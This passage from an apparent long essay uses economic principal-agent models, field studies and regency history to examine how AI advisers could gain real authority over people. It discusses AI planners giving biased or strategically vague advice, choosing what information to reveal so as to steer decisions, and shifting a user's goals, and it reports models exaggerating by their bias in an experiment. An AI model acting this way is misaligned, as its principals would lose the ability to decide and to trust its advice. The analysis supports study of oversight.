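People could lose influence even if no AI had goals of its own. niplav observes that when the AI in a human-AI pair is weaker than the person, it limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is better at most of the relevant tasks, the person becomes the limit, because she thinks more slowly and the AI has to translate its ideas into terms she can follow. AI systems without a human may then outcompete the pair. A faster interface helps only for a while. If it makes a person twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

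In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise predicts that companies will replace human managers with AI because keeping the humans would be a competitive disadvantage, even if nobody intends to surrender authority.

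The bottleneck argument has three premises: consulting people makes a system perform worse, better-performing systems displace worse ones, and nothing else compensates for the lost performance. It follows that the systems that remain will consult people very little. This is selection among human-AI composites, and it could happen even if the human's goals governed each of them at the start.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might find the trend hard to reverse. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's contributions. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did most of the work, people would lose this source of influence, and with it some of their power as voters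 and consumers. A government could support them from the profits of AI, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed their contributions. All this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so making each planner loyal to its user would not prevent it.

Consulting people slows an AI down much less when it happens rarely. If an AI takes one second to make a decision and a person takes a minute to check it, checking every decision raises the time per decision to 61 seconds, but checking one in a hundred raises the average only to 1.6 seconds. Revising the goals once a month would add almost no time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. It argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic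 way to regain it. So competition threatens step-by-step approval much more than the power to set goals, although someone who sees one decision in a hundred may not know when the goals need changing.

Societies can also change the rules of competition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, leaving out conflict, organised opposition and backlash. For instance, a law requiring human approval would not put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors also had to obey it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that states with advanced AI could stop protests before they became effective. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but they don't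 establish that the opposition would win.

Competition may at first encourage people to merge with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. During that period, joining an AI could protect someone's livelihood. But she would also face pressure to interfere less, since a person who questioned every suggestion would get less done than a colleague who approved them all.

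## Formal models of decision-makers who depend on better-informed advisers

Approving whatever a better-informed colleague suggests can be a sensible policy, even though it leaves the approver with little say. Economists have modelled this situation since the 1980s, usually for managers and their staff or officials and their experts. They call the party who wants a task done the *principal* and the party who does it for her the *agent*. In the off-switch game, the teacher was the principal, and the planner consulted her because she knew something it didn't. In most of the economists' models, the principal knows less than the agent. In all of them, the two parties want somewhat different things, but the adviser need not be hostile or the decision-maker foolish.

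### Approving what one cannot check

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how one person can hold formal authority over a decision while someone else has the real authority. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a principal can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical to her at first, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. She studies them and with probability E learns what each is worth. Her agent also studies them and succeeds with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only he succeeds, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better for her than nothing. If both fail, nothing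 happens. Her expected payoff is

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Here B is her profit from her own favourite project. The congruence parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. The last term, g_P(E), is the burden of her own studying, in time and effort.

Suppose E = 0.2, e = 0.9, α = 0.6 and B = 100. The principal finds out for herself in 20% of cases, which adds 20 to her expected payoff. In 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, she knows nothing but the agent does, and she approves his choice. These cases are worth 60 each to her on average, so they add 43.2. In the other 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens. Her expected payoff before effort costs is therefore 63.2, compared with 20 if she studied equally hard and had no adviser.

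A change in her tastes in projects would affect the outcome only in the 20% of cases where she was informed, while a change in his would affect it in the 72% where she wasn't, as long as his favourite was still better for her than nothing. By the counterfactual test, his goals govern most of the time, and she is three times better off for having hired him.

If their efforts stay the same, her formal authority to overrule him adds only 7.2 to her expected payoff, because it matters only when both are informed and they disagree. Without it, he would choose whenever he was informed and follow her suggestion otherwise, so she could expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 56.

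However, the principal and the adviser both choose their efforts, and each one's choice depends on the other's. In this example, raising E by one percentage point is worth (1 − αe)B/100 = 0.46 to the principal. Without an adviser it would be worth 1, and with an adviser who had e = 0.99 and α = 0.9 it would be worth only 0.11. So a person with a very good adviser has little reason to keep studying, and the less she studies, the more real authority the adviser has. If the music teacher's planner were nearly always right about hospitals and mostly shared her goals, she would gain little by reading up on them.

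An agent might be able to make studying projects easier for the principal, for instance by telling her which ones are worth a look. Aghion and Tirole work out when he would want to. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, and he can expect a fraction β of his own best benefit. If she is uninformed, he gets his full benefit with probability e. He therefore gains from her being better informed only if β is greater than e. With β = 0.6 and e = 0.9, he would not help her. The condition becomes stricter as the agent improves. An agent who succeeded 99% of the time would want the principal to be able to check his work only if their interests were more than 99% congruent.

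Several circumstances give an agent more real authority while the principal keeps all the formal authority:

- **Overload.** A principal with many subordinates can't study each one's projects. The model implies that the best-run firms are always somewhat overloaded, because overload is a believable promise not to interfere.
- **Urgency.** If a product will soon be obsolete, time spent checking the plan uses up time for selling the product, so the principal checks briefly or not at all.
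- **Reputation.** A manager who deals with many subordinates may benefit from becoming known for stepping in only on important matters.
- **Performance pay.** Paying the agent out of the profits makes him work harder and gives the principal less reason to watch him.
- **Several principals.** Each may leave the checking to the others, and an agent can sometimes play them off against one another. But several people checking can also catch more than one would.

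A person joined to a fast AI would probably face severe overload and urgency, because the AI could raise hundreds of questions a day and lose value with every minute it waited for an answer. Performance pay is more encouraging. If the agent's bonus is large enough, he gives up his private benefit and always recommends the option the principal prefers. He then has real authority, but her goals govern, much as the man's goals did in the example of the helpful wheelchair.

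Aghion and Tirole's main argument for leaving employees alone is that they put less effort into finding good projects when they expect their boss to overrule them, so the boss may gain by interfering less. This argument applies less well to AI, because an AI planner doesn't obviously need that encouragement.

The principal also rubber-stamps proposals only if she expects to gain from doing so. If she knows that one kind of project would hurt her, and the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve any project until he shows that it isn't that kind. A person who can't judge between hospitals could still demand evidence that a move wouldn't bankrupt her, but she has to know which harms to ask about. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to companies that use AI, warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority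 even if managers still approve every decision.

### Advice that nobody can verify

A principal who knows how her adviser is biased can correct for the bias instead of accepting or rejecting his advice whole. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can tell such a principal when sending a message has no direct effect on his payoff. Economists call this communication *cheap talk* if the listener also can't verify it.

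In the simplest version, a number t lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser sees t. The decision-maker wants her decision to equal t, while the adviser wants it to equal t + b, where the constant b is his bias. Both of them know b, and each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal.

For example, t could be how strictly the teacher should limit her late nights, given her own goals and the state of her heart, where 0 means no limit and 1 means no late concerts at all. The planner knows the state of her heart, and its preferred limit is 0.05 stricter than hers. If she believed its exact figures, it would do best to add 0.05 to them. If she responded by subtracting 0.05, it would do best to add 0.10. The planner therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, because whatever correction she applies, it gains by exaggerating a little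 more.

Vague reports can still be credible, because a planner that can only say "low", "medium" or "high" can't exaggerate slightly. If the true value is in the middle of the low range, saying "medium" would make her much stricter than even the planner wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in all stable communication in their model, the adviser divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the published proof and confirmed the theorem.

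The sizes of the ranges follow from the boundaries between them. The teacher responds to each message by choosing the middle of its range. When t lies exactly on a boundary, the planner must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its ideal, t + b, must be equally far from the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L and the upper one has length M, this means

L/2 + b = M/2 − b, so M = L + 4b.

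Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the first has length L₁, they fill the whole interval when

N·L₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L₁ has to be positive, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the planner can send at most three distinguishable messages. The ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1, and the teacher responds with 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. "Low" is the most precise message because it goes against the planner's bias. With b = 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, so the planner can't tell the teacher anything she would have reason to act on. Cutting the bias tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, raises the maximum number of messages only from three to ten.

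These figures are the best case. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in a survey, also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the adviser has no reason to say anything useful. The words also have no built-in meaning, so the adviser could just as well use the names of football teams, as Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*.

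Language models acting as the adviser have revealed much more than the theory allows. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models this role, told them the bias and the payoffs, and collected almost 40,000 messages. They scored how much the messages revealed from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With a bias of 0.12, the theory allows a score of 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that kept breaking the required format. They mostly reported the true value plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. When a prompt told them how many ranges to use, the four newer reasoning models could often state the correct ranges, but the other four almost never could. So some of the models could be strategically vague but didn't do this unprompted.

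However, vagueness wouldn't have helped the models in this experiment. The listener was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to correct for the exaggeration, and the models did best by being transparent. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do in a setting where vagueness did help them.

If the teacher didn't know about the bias and took "true value plus 0.05" at face value, she would make exactly the decision the planner wanted every time. Knowing about it would let her subtract 0.05 from a number, but it is hard to see how she could subtract it from a feeling of unease that an implant had produced in her brain.

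### Choosing what to find out

An adviser can steer a decision-maker even when she knows exactly what he is doing and receives only true reports. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

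If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30. When the judge sees this result, she correctly calculates that the probability of guilt is 30/60 = 0.5, and she convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, but if the investigation incriminated 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would slightly prefer to convict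 and would convict 59 defendants.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. The judge's beliefs have to average out to 0.3 across all the results she might see, because otherwise she would be reasoning badly. In this case,

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The judge convicts only if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so beliefs that average 0.3 can produce convictions at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. Under the best design, she is certain of innocence when she acquits and believes the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 when she convicts.

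The investigation doesn't help the judge. She would have been right about 70 defendants if she had acquitted everyone, and with the investigation she is still right about 70, of whom 30 are guilty and 40 are innocent.

The judge's goals still limit what the prosecutor can achieve. If she required a 0.9 probability of guilt before convicting, the best investigation for him would lead to convictions in 0.3/0.9, or one third, of cases. By the counterfactual test, both parties' goals govern in part, hers through the standard of proof and his through the choice of what to investigate. His choice is a control point because he does not decide the verdict himself.

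The model assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser who can't make this commitment would gain no more from communicating, so their figures are an upper limit on what any adviser can achieve by conveying information. An AI adviser may fit the assumption better than a human one, since its software fixes in advance what it will look up and report. Suppose the teacher thinks the probability that her local clinic is inadequate is 0.3 and would move if it reached 0.5. A planner that chose which records to request could get her to move in 60% of such cases without telling her anything false.

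*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) analyzes how much a person can gain from such an adviser over a longer list of questions. The person wants to answer as many yes-or-no questions correctly as possible, and the AI, which knows all the answers, wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent of one another, she does no better than by guessing from what she already knew. If they are related, she can gain, because a report that serves the AI on one question may reveal the answer to another. But her score never rises by more than half, and the largest gain the paper demonstrates is about 26%.

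Competition between advisers could help the decision-maker more. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. No single AI shares the doctor's aims, but their biases cancel out, so a weighted average of their goals matches hers. Collina and colleagues prove for several versions of the game that, under this condition, she can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser. In a test on ethical judgements, they simulated up to 100 imperfect advisers by rewording a prompt, and the best weighted mix matched the target much better than any single adviser did.

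Biases that all the advisers share don't cancel out. If every vendor profits when customers keep their subscriptions, consulting more of their products won't correct for that incentive. The result also gives a reason to prefer loose coupling, because a person can consult five chatbots much more easily than live with five implants.

### Weights that follow predictions

The parts of a joined system could agree at the start on a policy that serves them both, instead of one part advising and the other deciding. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study such policies when the parties disagree about the facts. Their parties are people, companies or states that share one AI, but the mathematics applies to any two parties with goals and beliefs. Critch and Russell look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse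 for the other.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose that it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them then expects

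0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this policy, because each expects to win what is in effect a bet.

A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's wishes fixed weights couldn't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, giving her the whole cake scores 30w, giving it to him scores 30(1 − w), and splitting it scores 20. These scores don't depend on the cake's colour, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. It would split the cake whenever w was between one third and two thirds.

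Critch and Russell prove that in an optimal policy, each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. Alice now has 0.9 of the total weight, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the algebra resembles the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, although the robot uses it to update how much each party's wishes count rather than how likely each theory is to be true.

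Even a modest advantage in prediction becomes overwhelming over many observations. Suppose the teacher and her planner agree on such a policy with equal weights, and the planner gives twice as much probability as she does to each thing that then happens. After ten observations, the ratio of their weights is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in the planner's favour. Even if she had started with a thousand times the planner's weight, their weights would now be roughly equal. From then on, changing her wishes would have less and less effect on what the pair did, so the planner's goals would come to govern under a policy she had chosen because it looked good to her.

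A real record would be less one-sided. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.8 to her feeling unwell after a late concert, and she assigns 0.4. Each time she feels unwell, the ratio doubles in the planner's favour. Each time she feels fine, it falls to a third of its previous value, because the planner gave that outcome 0.2 and she gave it 0.6. After eight bad nights and two good ones, the ratio would be 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1.

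The shift disappears if the two parties start with the same beliefs. Both then give the same probability to every observation, so their weights are always multiplied by the same number and the ratio between them never changes. A policy with fixed weights is therefore optimal for them, as the economist John Harsanyi had proved earlier. The teacher loses influence because she relies on her own forecasts when the planner's are more accurate. If she had adopted the planner's forecasts before they settled on a policy, its skill at forecasting would not have reduced her influence.

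The policy also has to be binding. Critch and Russell assume that the parties have no control over the system after they create it, and leave modelling parties with continuing control to later work. A teacher who could renegotiate after five lost bets would presumably want to. Their theorem describes what parties would rationally agree to in advance. It does not imply that an AI trained in the usual way would shift the weights it gives to the parties' goals like this.

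### Whether better information means control

The models differ on what an adviser gains by knowing more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser gets his way whenever he is informed and the principal isn't. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the planner's bias never makes the teacher stricter on average, because she allows for it. Her decisions average 0.5, as they would if she could see the truth herself. But the bias makes the planner's advice vaguer, which leaves both of them worse off. The planner would do better by its own standards if it could commit to telling her the exact truth.

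But a decision-maker in that position may prefer to give up the decision. With a bias of 0.05, the teacher's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) is about 0.13 if she decides on the planner's advice and 0.29 if she has no information. If the planner decides, the result always misses her ideal by 0.05. She therefore does better by letting it decide, and on these assumptions that remains true until the bias reaches about 0.29. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers to hand control to a better-informed agent rather than ask for his advice, unless their conflict is large relative to her uncertainty. It also shows that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

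With the numbers used for Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal did better by keeping formal authority (63.2) than by giving it up (56). With the efforts held fixed, her right to overrule the agent does her no harm when she is uninformed, because he still recommends his favourite and she still gains from approving it. In cheap talk, the adviser is vague because she has the right to decide. A person deciding how much control to keep over an AI would therefore need to know whether keeping it makes the AI's advice less informative. Dessein's reason for handing over control is much weaker if the AI reveals nearly all its information even when she might overrule it, as the language models did, and she knows its bias well enough to correct for the exaggeration.

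Deimen and Szalay reach a stronger conclusion about a company with two divisions, one of which gathers information and advises the other. The informed division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other division takes the advice at face value. The resulting decision is the one the informed division prefers, regardless of which division has the formal right to decide.

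In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict nearly half of innocent defendants, although he starts out knowing no more than the judge. His power comes from deciding what both of them will learn. In Critch and Russell's model, superior forecasting brings control only if the other party keeps disagreeing. So a large capability asymmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for the adviser's goals to govern. A second source of information could give a person some protection, as could a willingness to accept good forecasts without accepting the forecaster's goals.

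All four models hold the parties' goals fixed, but a tightly coupled AI might be able to change them. If the planner gradually made the teacher want to be 0.05 stricter than she originally did, the two would no longer be in conflict. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the planner could then tell her the exact truth, she could safely believe it, and she would choose what it had wanted all along. Judged by her new wishes, she would be better off than when she could trust it only to say "low", "medium" or "high".

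## Field data on experts who serve clients, shareholders and legislatures

Estate agents, obstetricians and chief executives all know more than the people they serve and want somewhat different things. Researchers have measured how far such experts shift results in their own favour. The most useful studies compare cases that differ in one side's knowledge or incentives but are otherwise mostly alike, which is roughly what the counterfactual test requires.

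### Estate agents and their own homes

A home seller pays her estate agent a percentage of the sale price so that he will also want it to be high. But if he keeps 1.5%, holding out for another $10,000 earns him only $150, and he has to arrange more viewings and wait longer for his fee. He may do better by persuading her to take an early offer, and she may not know the market well enough to object.

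The conflict disappears when an agent sells his own home. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, measured the conflict's effect by comparing such sales with others, using records of nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, about 3,300 of them by agents who owned the house. After they controlled for the houses' recorded features, agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Han and Hong (2020) cite an earlier study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that also found that agents got higher prices for their own homes.

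On a $300,000 house, a 3.7% gap is $11,100, and the agent's share of that would be about $167. So a minor convenience for the expert can cost the client many times what the expert gains. Part of the gap may exist because agents buy homes with attractions that the records miss, or because they are more patient sellers. Even if the whole gap is due to the agents' incentives, the clients got about 96% of what the agents got, and they sold houses that they wanted to sell.

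### Doctors as patients

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied clients who knew nearly as much as the expert. Under the usual American fee arrangements, an obstetrician earns several hundred dollars more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal delivery, and the operation takes less time on average. Johnson and Rehavi matched California's birth records for 1996–2005 with the state's register of doctors, then compared 3,286 first-time mothers who were doctors with about 579,000 others from families with at least one college-educated parent.

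In most hospitals, mothers who were doctors were 2.1 percentage points, or about 7%, less likely to have a caesarean than similar mothers who were not. The whole difference came from operations that began after the mother had tried labour, when guidelines are often vague and there is no time for a second opinion. In Texas, the gap was about 4 points for doctors whose specialties were relevant to childbirth and much smaller for other doctors. Doctors were also less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician.

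About 15% of the California births took place in hospitals with the opposite incentive. A health maintenance organisation (HMO), a type of insurer, owned these hospitals and paid most of their doctors a salary, so extra operations cost it money. Mothers who were not doctors had caesarean rates almost 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital, after adjustment for risk. By the counterfactual test, the provider's interests partly governed how the less informed women gave birth but had no detectable effect on the informed ones. Women choose their insurers, so this was not an experiment, but the pattern was similar among those who went to the nearest hospital.

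Outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were doctors also had fewer infections and serious tears than other mothers. Mothers who were not doctors had more tears and haemorrhages in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, which may mean that the HMO's incentive led to too few operations.

Johnson and Rehavi's model explains why a doctor might treat an uninformed patient fairly well. The doctor can't tell for certain which patients are able to judge her advice, and she dislikes giving bad advice to one who can. Let p be the probability that a patient is informed, and π the extra profit from operating, measured on the same scale as that dislike. In the simplest version, the doctor operates on patients whose medical need falls short of the proper threshold by up to

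(1 − p)π / 2p

If p is the probability that the patient is informed, the limit on the distortion is 0.06π when p is 90%, 0.5π at 50%, and 4.5π at 10%. An uninformed patient therefore gets some protection when the expert thinks she might be informed. The music teacher might not get this protection from her planner. If her implant showed the planner exactly how little she knew about cardiology, p would be close to zero, where the formula sets no limit on the distortion.

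Knowledge does not always change a patient's treatment much. In another study of doctors as patients, reported by The Hospitalist, Frakes and co-authors concluded that most overuse of low-value care and underuse of high-value care probably had causes other than patients' ignorance. They suggested that even nearly fully informed patients may generally defer to the doctor treating them. Knowing enough to catch an adviser's errors helps only if the client is also willing to argue.

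### Pay for luck

Shareholders have trouble judging a chief executive because profits depend on many things besides the executive's work. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) studied gains that no executive could have caused, such as an oil company's profits after a rise in the world oil price. Pay rose about as much with a dollar of profit from luck as with any other dollar, whereas shareholders paying for good management would have excluded such gains. Companies with a large shareholder on the board paid less for luck, which suggests that executives had more influence over their own pay when no one with a large stake was monitoring them.

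The sums were small relative to the companies' profits. Choi, Gipper and Shi (2020), in *Executive Pay for Luck*, estimate that from 1997 to 2006 a chief executive received an extra $3.46 for each $1,000 of lucky profit. Over the next decade this amount fell by 98%, and two other measures of pay for luck fell by about half. Choi and colleagues associate the fall with rules that made companies disclose more about how they set pay. The decline was large among companies that adopted the new disclosures most thoroughly, though they caution that their evidence is not necessarily causal.

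Some pay for luck may not reflect executive power. When the oil price rises, rival oil companies would also offer a good manager more, so a board acting entirely for its shareholders might pay more to keep him. But if disclosure did cause the decline, it did so without making shareholders better at running companies, since they only had to watch how pay moved with one other variable.

### Captured regulators and oversized bureaus

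Governments rely on experts too, but nobody can observe how a policy would have turned out under an honest adviser, so arguments about who controls whom are harder to settle. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. Political scientists now use the term *capture* when a decision-maker regularly serves the interests of those it is meant to direct or oversee.

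Stigler's mechanism depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $5 each and brings ten firms $5 million each. The firms will hire lawyers and analysts to defend it, while hardly any customer will spend an evening opposing it to save $5. The regulator and the politicians who appointed him then hear mostly from the firms. Stigler's evidence included the finding that, in the early 1930s, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries competed more directly with the railways.

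In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen examined a government bureau and the legislature that funds it. The bureau wants the largest budget it can get. It knows its own costs, while the legislature knows only how much it values the service. The bureau offers the legislature a single package to accept or reject.

For example, suppose that each mile of a new road costs $60 million, and that the value of an extra mile falls steadily from $100 million for the first towards zero for the hundredth. The legislature would do best with 40 miles, because each further mile is worth less than it costs. Those 40 miles are worth $3,200 million and cost $2,400 million, a gain of $800 million. But 80 miles are worth $4,800 million and cost the same, so the bureau can propose 80 miles and the legislature has no reason to prefer building no road. The bureau then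 builds twice the ideal amount, and the public loses the entire $800 million gain.

This is the most severe distortion in any of these examples, but the legislature still gets something it wanted, just too much of it. The distortion also depends on the legislature being offered a single package. If it could get honest prices for 20, 40 and 60 miles, it would choose 40. A planner that offered the teacher one complete plan for her life, with no way to change parts of it, would have a similar advantage.

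### Control that looks like neglect

An agency that expects punishment for displeasing Congress will try not to displease it, so an obedient agency and a neglected one can both go years without a reprimand. Weingast and Moran (1983) made this point in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, at a time when many observers thought US agencies were out of control because Congress seldom overturned what they did. To tell obedience from neglect, they examined what happened when the overseers' goals changed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had pursued an activist programme in the 1970s, and members of Congress then fiercely criticised it as a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran found that the kinds of cases it brought had followed the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. The criticism began after less activist senators replaced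 the members who had encouraged the programme.

Legislators can oversee an agency without matching its expertise. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways of doing so. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of the agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information, hearings and courts, and waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because with patrols it would spend most of its time on decisions that nobody minds.

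An alarm works only if someone notices the harm and can report it. Stigler's customers, who lose $5 each, may never do so. The teacher who believes that she chose to move to the city would not complain, although her sister might.

Carpenter and Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), object that scholars often infer capture just from a policy that an industry likes. They want evidence showing what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps the public but less than it should.

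### When legislators lose experience

In the early 1990s, 21 American states deliberately reduced their legislators' experience by adopting term limits, most commonly of eight years. Turnover afterwards could be very high. Niemi and Rulison (2011) report in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* that newcomers made up 60% of Michigan's lower house in 1998.

Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*. Term limits had virtually no effect on the types of people who won office, including their ideology. The comparison is useful here because the legislators, who are the principals, became less experienced while their goals probably stayed much the same. Governors and the bureaucracy gained power over legislation, and party leaders and committee chairs lost influence.

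These findings rest on what legislators reported about influence and don't show how many laws came out differently. Some of the power also went to governors, whom voters elect too. Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms?*, surveyed the heads of state agencies instead. Term limits did not change how often agencies and legislators dealt with each other overall, but they significantly reduced contacts in which someone was seeking information. New legislators may ask less because they don't yet know what to ask, whereas the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model stops studying because her adviser is so good.

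Control may depend on the balance of expertise between the two sides. Boushey and McGrath (2016) argue that where the legislature and executive are both highly professional, as in California, legislators can choose what to delegate and still keep control of policy.

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2019) compared the texts of state laws as policies spread across the country, and found that legislatures with fewer resources, such as staff and time in session, copied more wording from other states. Legislators who copy text without the staff to analyse it also adopt its drafters' choices, perhaps without noticing. Copying alone is not evidence of capture, though, because a small state may be wise to use a good law that another state has already drafted.

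### Why the distortions stay small

Where researchers could measure the expert's influence precisely, it shifted the outcome but did not replace the client's main goal. The houses sold, about two births in a hundred went differently, and shareholders kept almost all of the profits that came from luck. The work on legislatures is less precise, but it also reports shifts in influence and more borrowed text, while legislators kept their own ideological views. Experts therefore seem to shift outcomes much more often than they replace their clients' goals.

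Researchers' choice of cases favours this conclusion. They can measure a distortion only if they know what the undistorted result would be, and they mostly study relationships that clients still find worth having. A client whose adviser had changed what she wanted would look satisfied in this kind of data. Small distortions would also add up faster with a planner, because it would take part in far more decisions than an estate agent does.

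Several limits on human experts might be missing when a person is joined to an AI. A home seller can ask three agents for a valuation, and can leave the one she hires when the contract runs out. A person with an AI planner implanted in her may have no rival expert with the same access to her body and history. Removing the planner might mean surgery and losing the memories and skills she had come to keep in it. A child king was in a similar position, since he could not dismiss his regent.

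Courts can hold doctors liable for bad treatment, and they might do the same to the maker of a planner if the user could show that the planner had harmed her. But liability may not explain much of doctors' good behaviour in childbirth. Johnson and Rehavi, reviewing earlier work, describe even the largest estimated effects of malpractice risk as relatively small, and the studies reach different conclusions about whether that risk leads to more caesareans or fewer.

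Comparable intelligence is the hardest protection to reproduce. Obstetricians are not much cleverer than their patients, and a patient who goes to medical school can learn what they know. The doctors in California show how much that knowledge can help, even in a delivery room where the patient can neither leave nor consult anyone else. No course of study would let the teacher match an AI that planned far better than any human. She might use a second AI to check the first, but then she would have to judge the advice of both.

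## The historical record of regents and chief ministers

A royal succession comes close to the counterfactual test, because a new ruler often has different wishes while the chief minister stays the same. When the new ruler is a child, the minister is also far more capable than the ruler, since a six-year-old can't judge a treaty.

### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and parts of its neighbours, from the fifth century. Each king chose a mayor of the palace from the leading noble families to run his household. The kingdom had few other officials, so the household was most of the government. The mayor managed the royal estates, influenced who received land and offices, and controlled access to the king. Several seventh-century kings inherited as children, so the mayors governed for years at a time.

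In 687 Pepin of Herstal, mayor of the eastern kingdom, defeated his western rivals at the battle of Tertry and became the most powerful man in the realm. His family kept the office from then on, although his son Charles Martel had to fight for it. Charles built an army of followers and rewarded them partly with church land. When the king died in 737, Charles did not appoint another, and the Franks had no king for six years.

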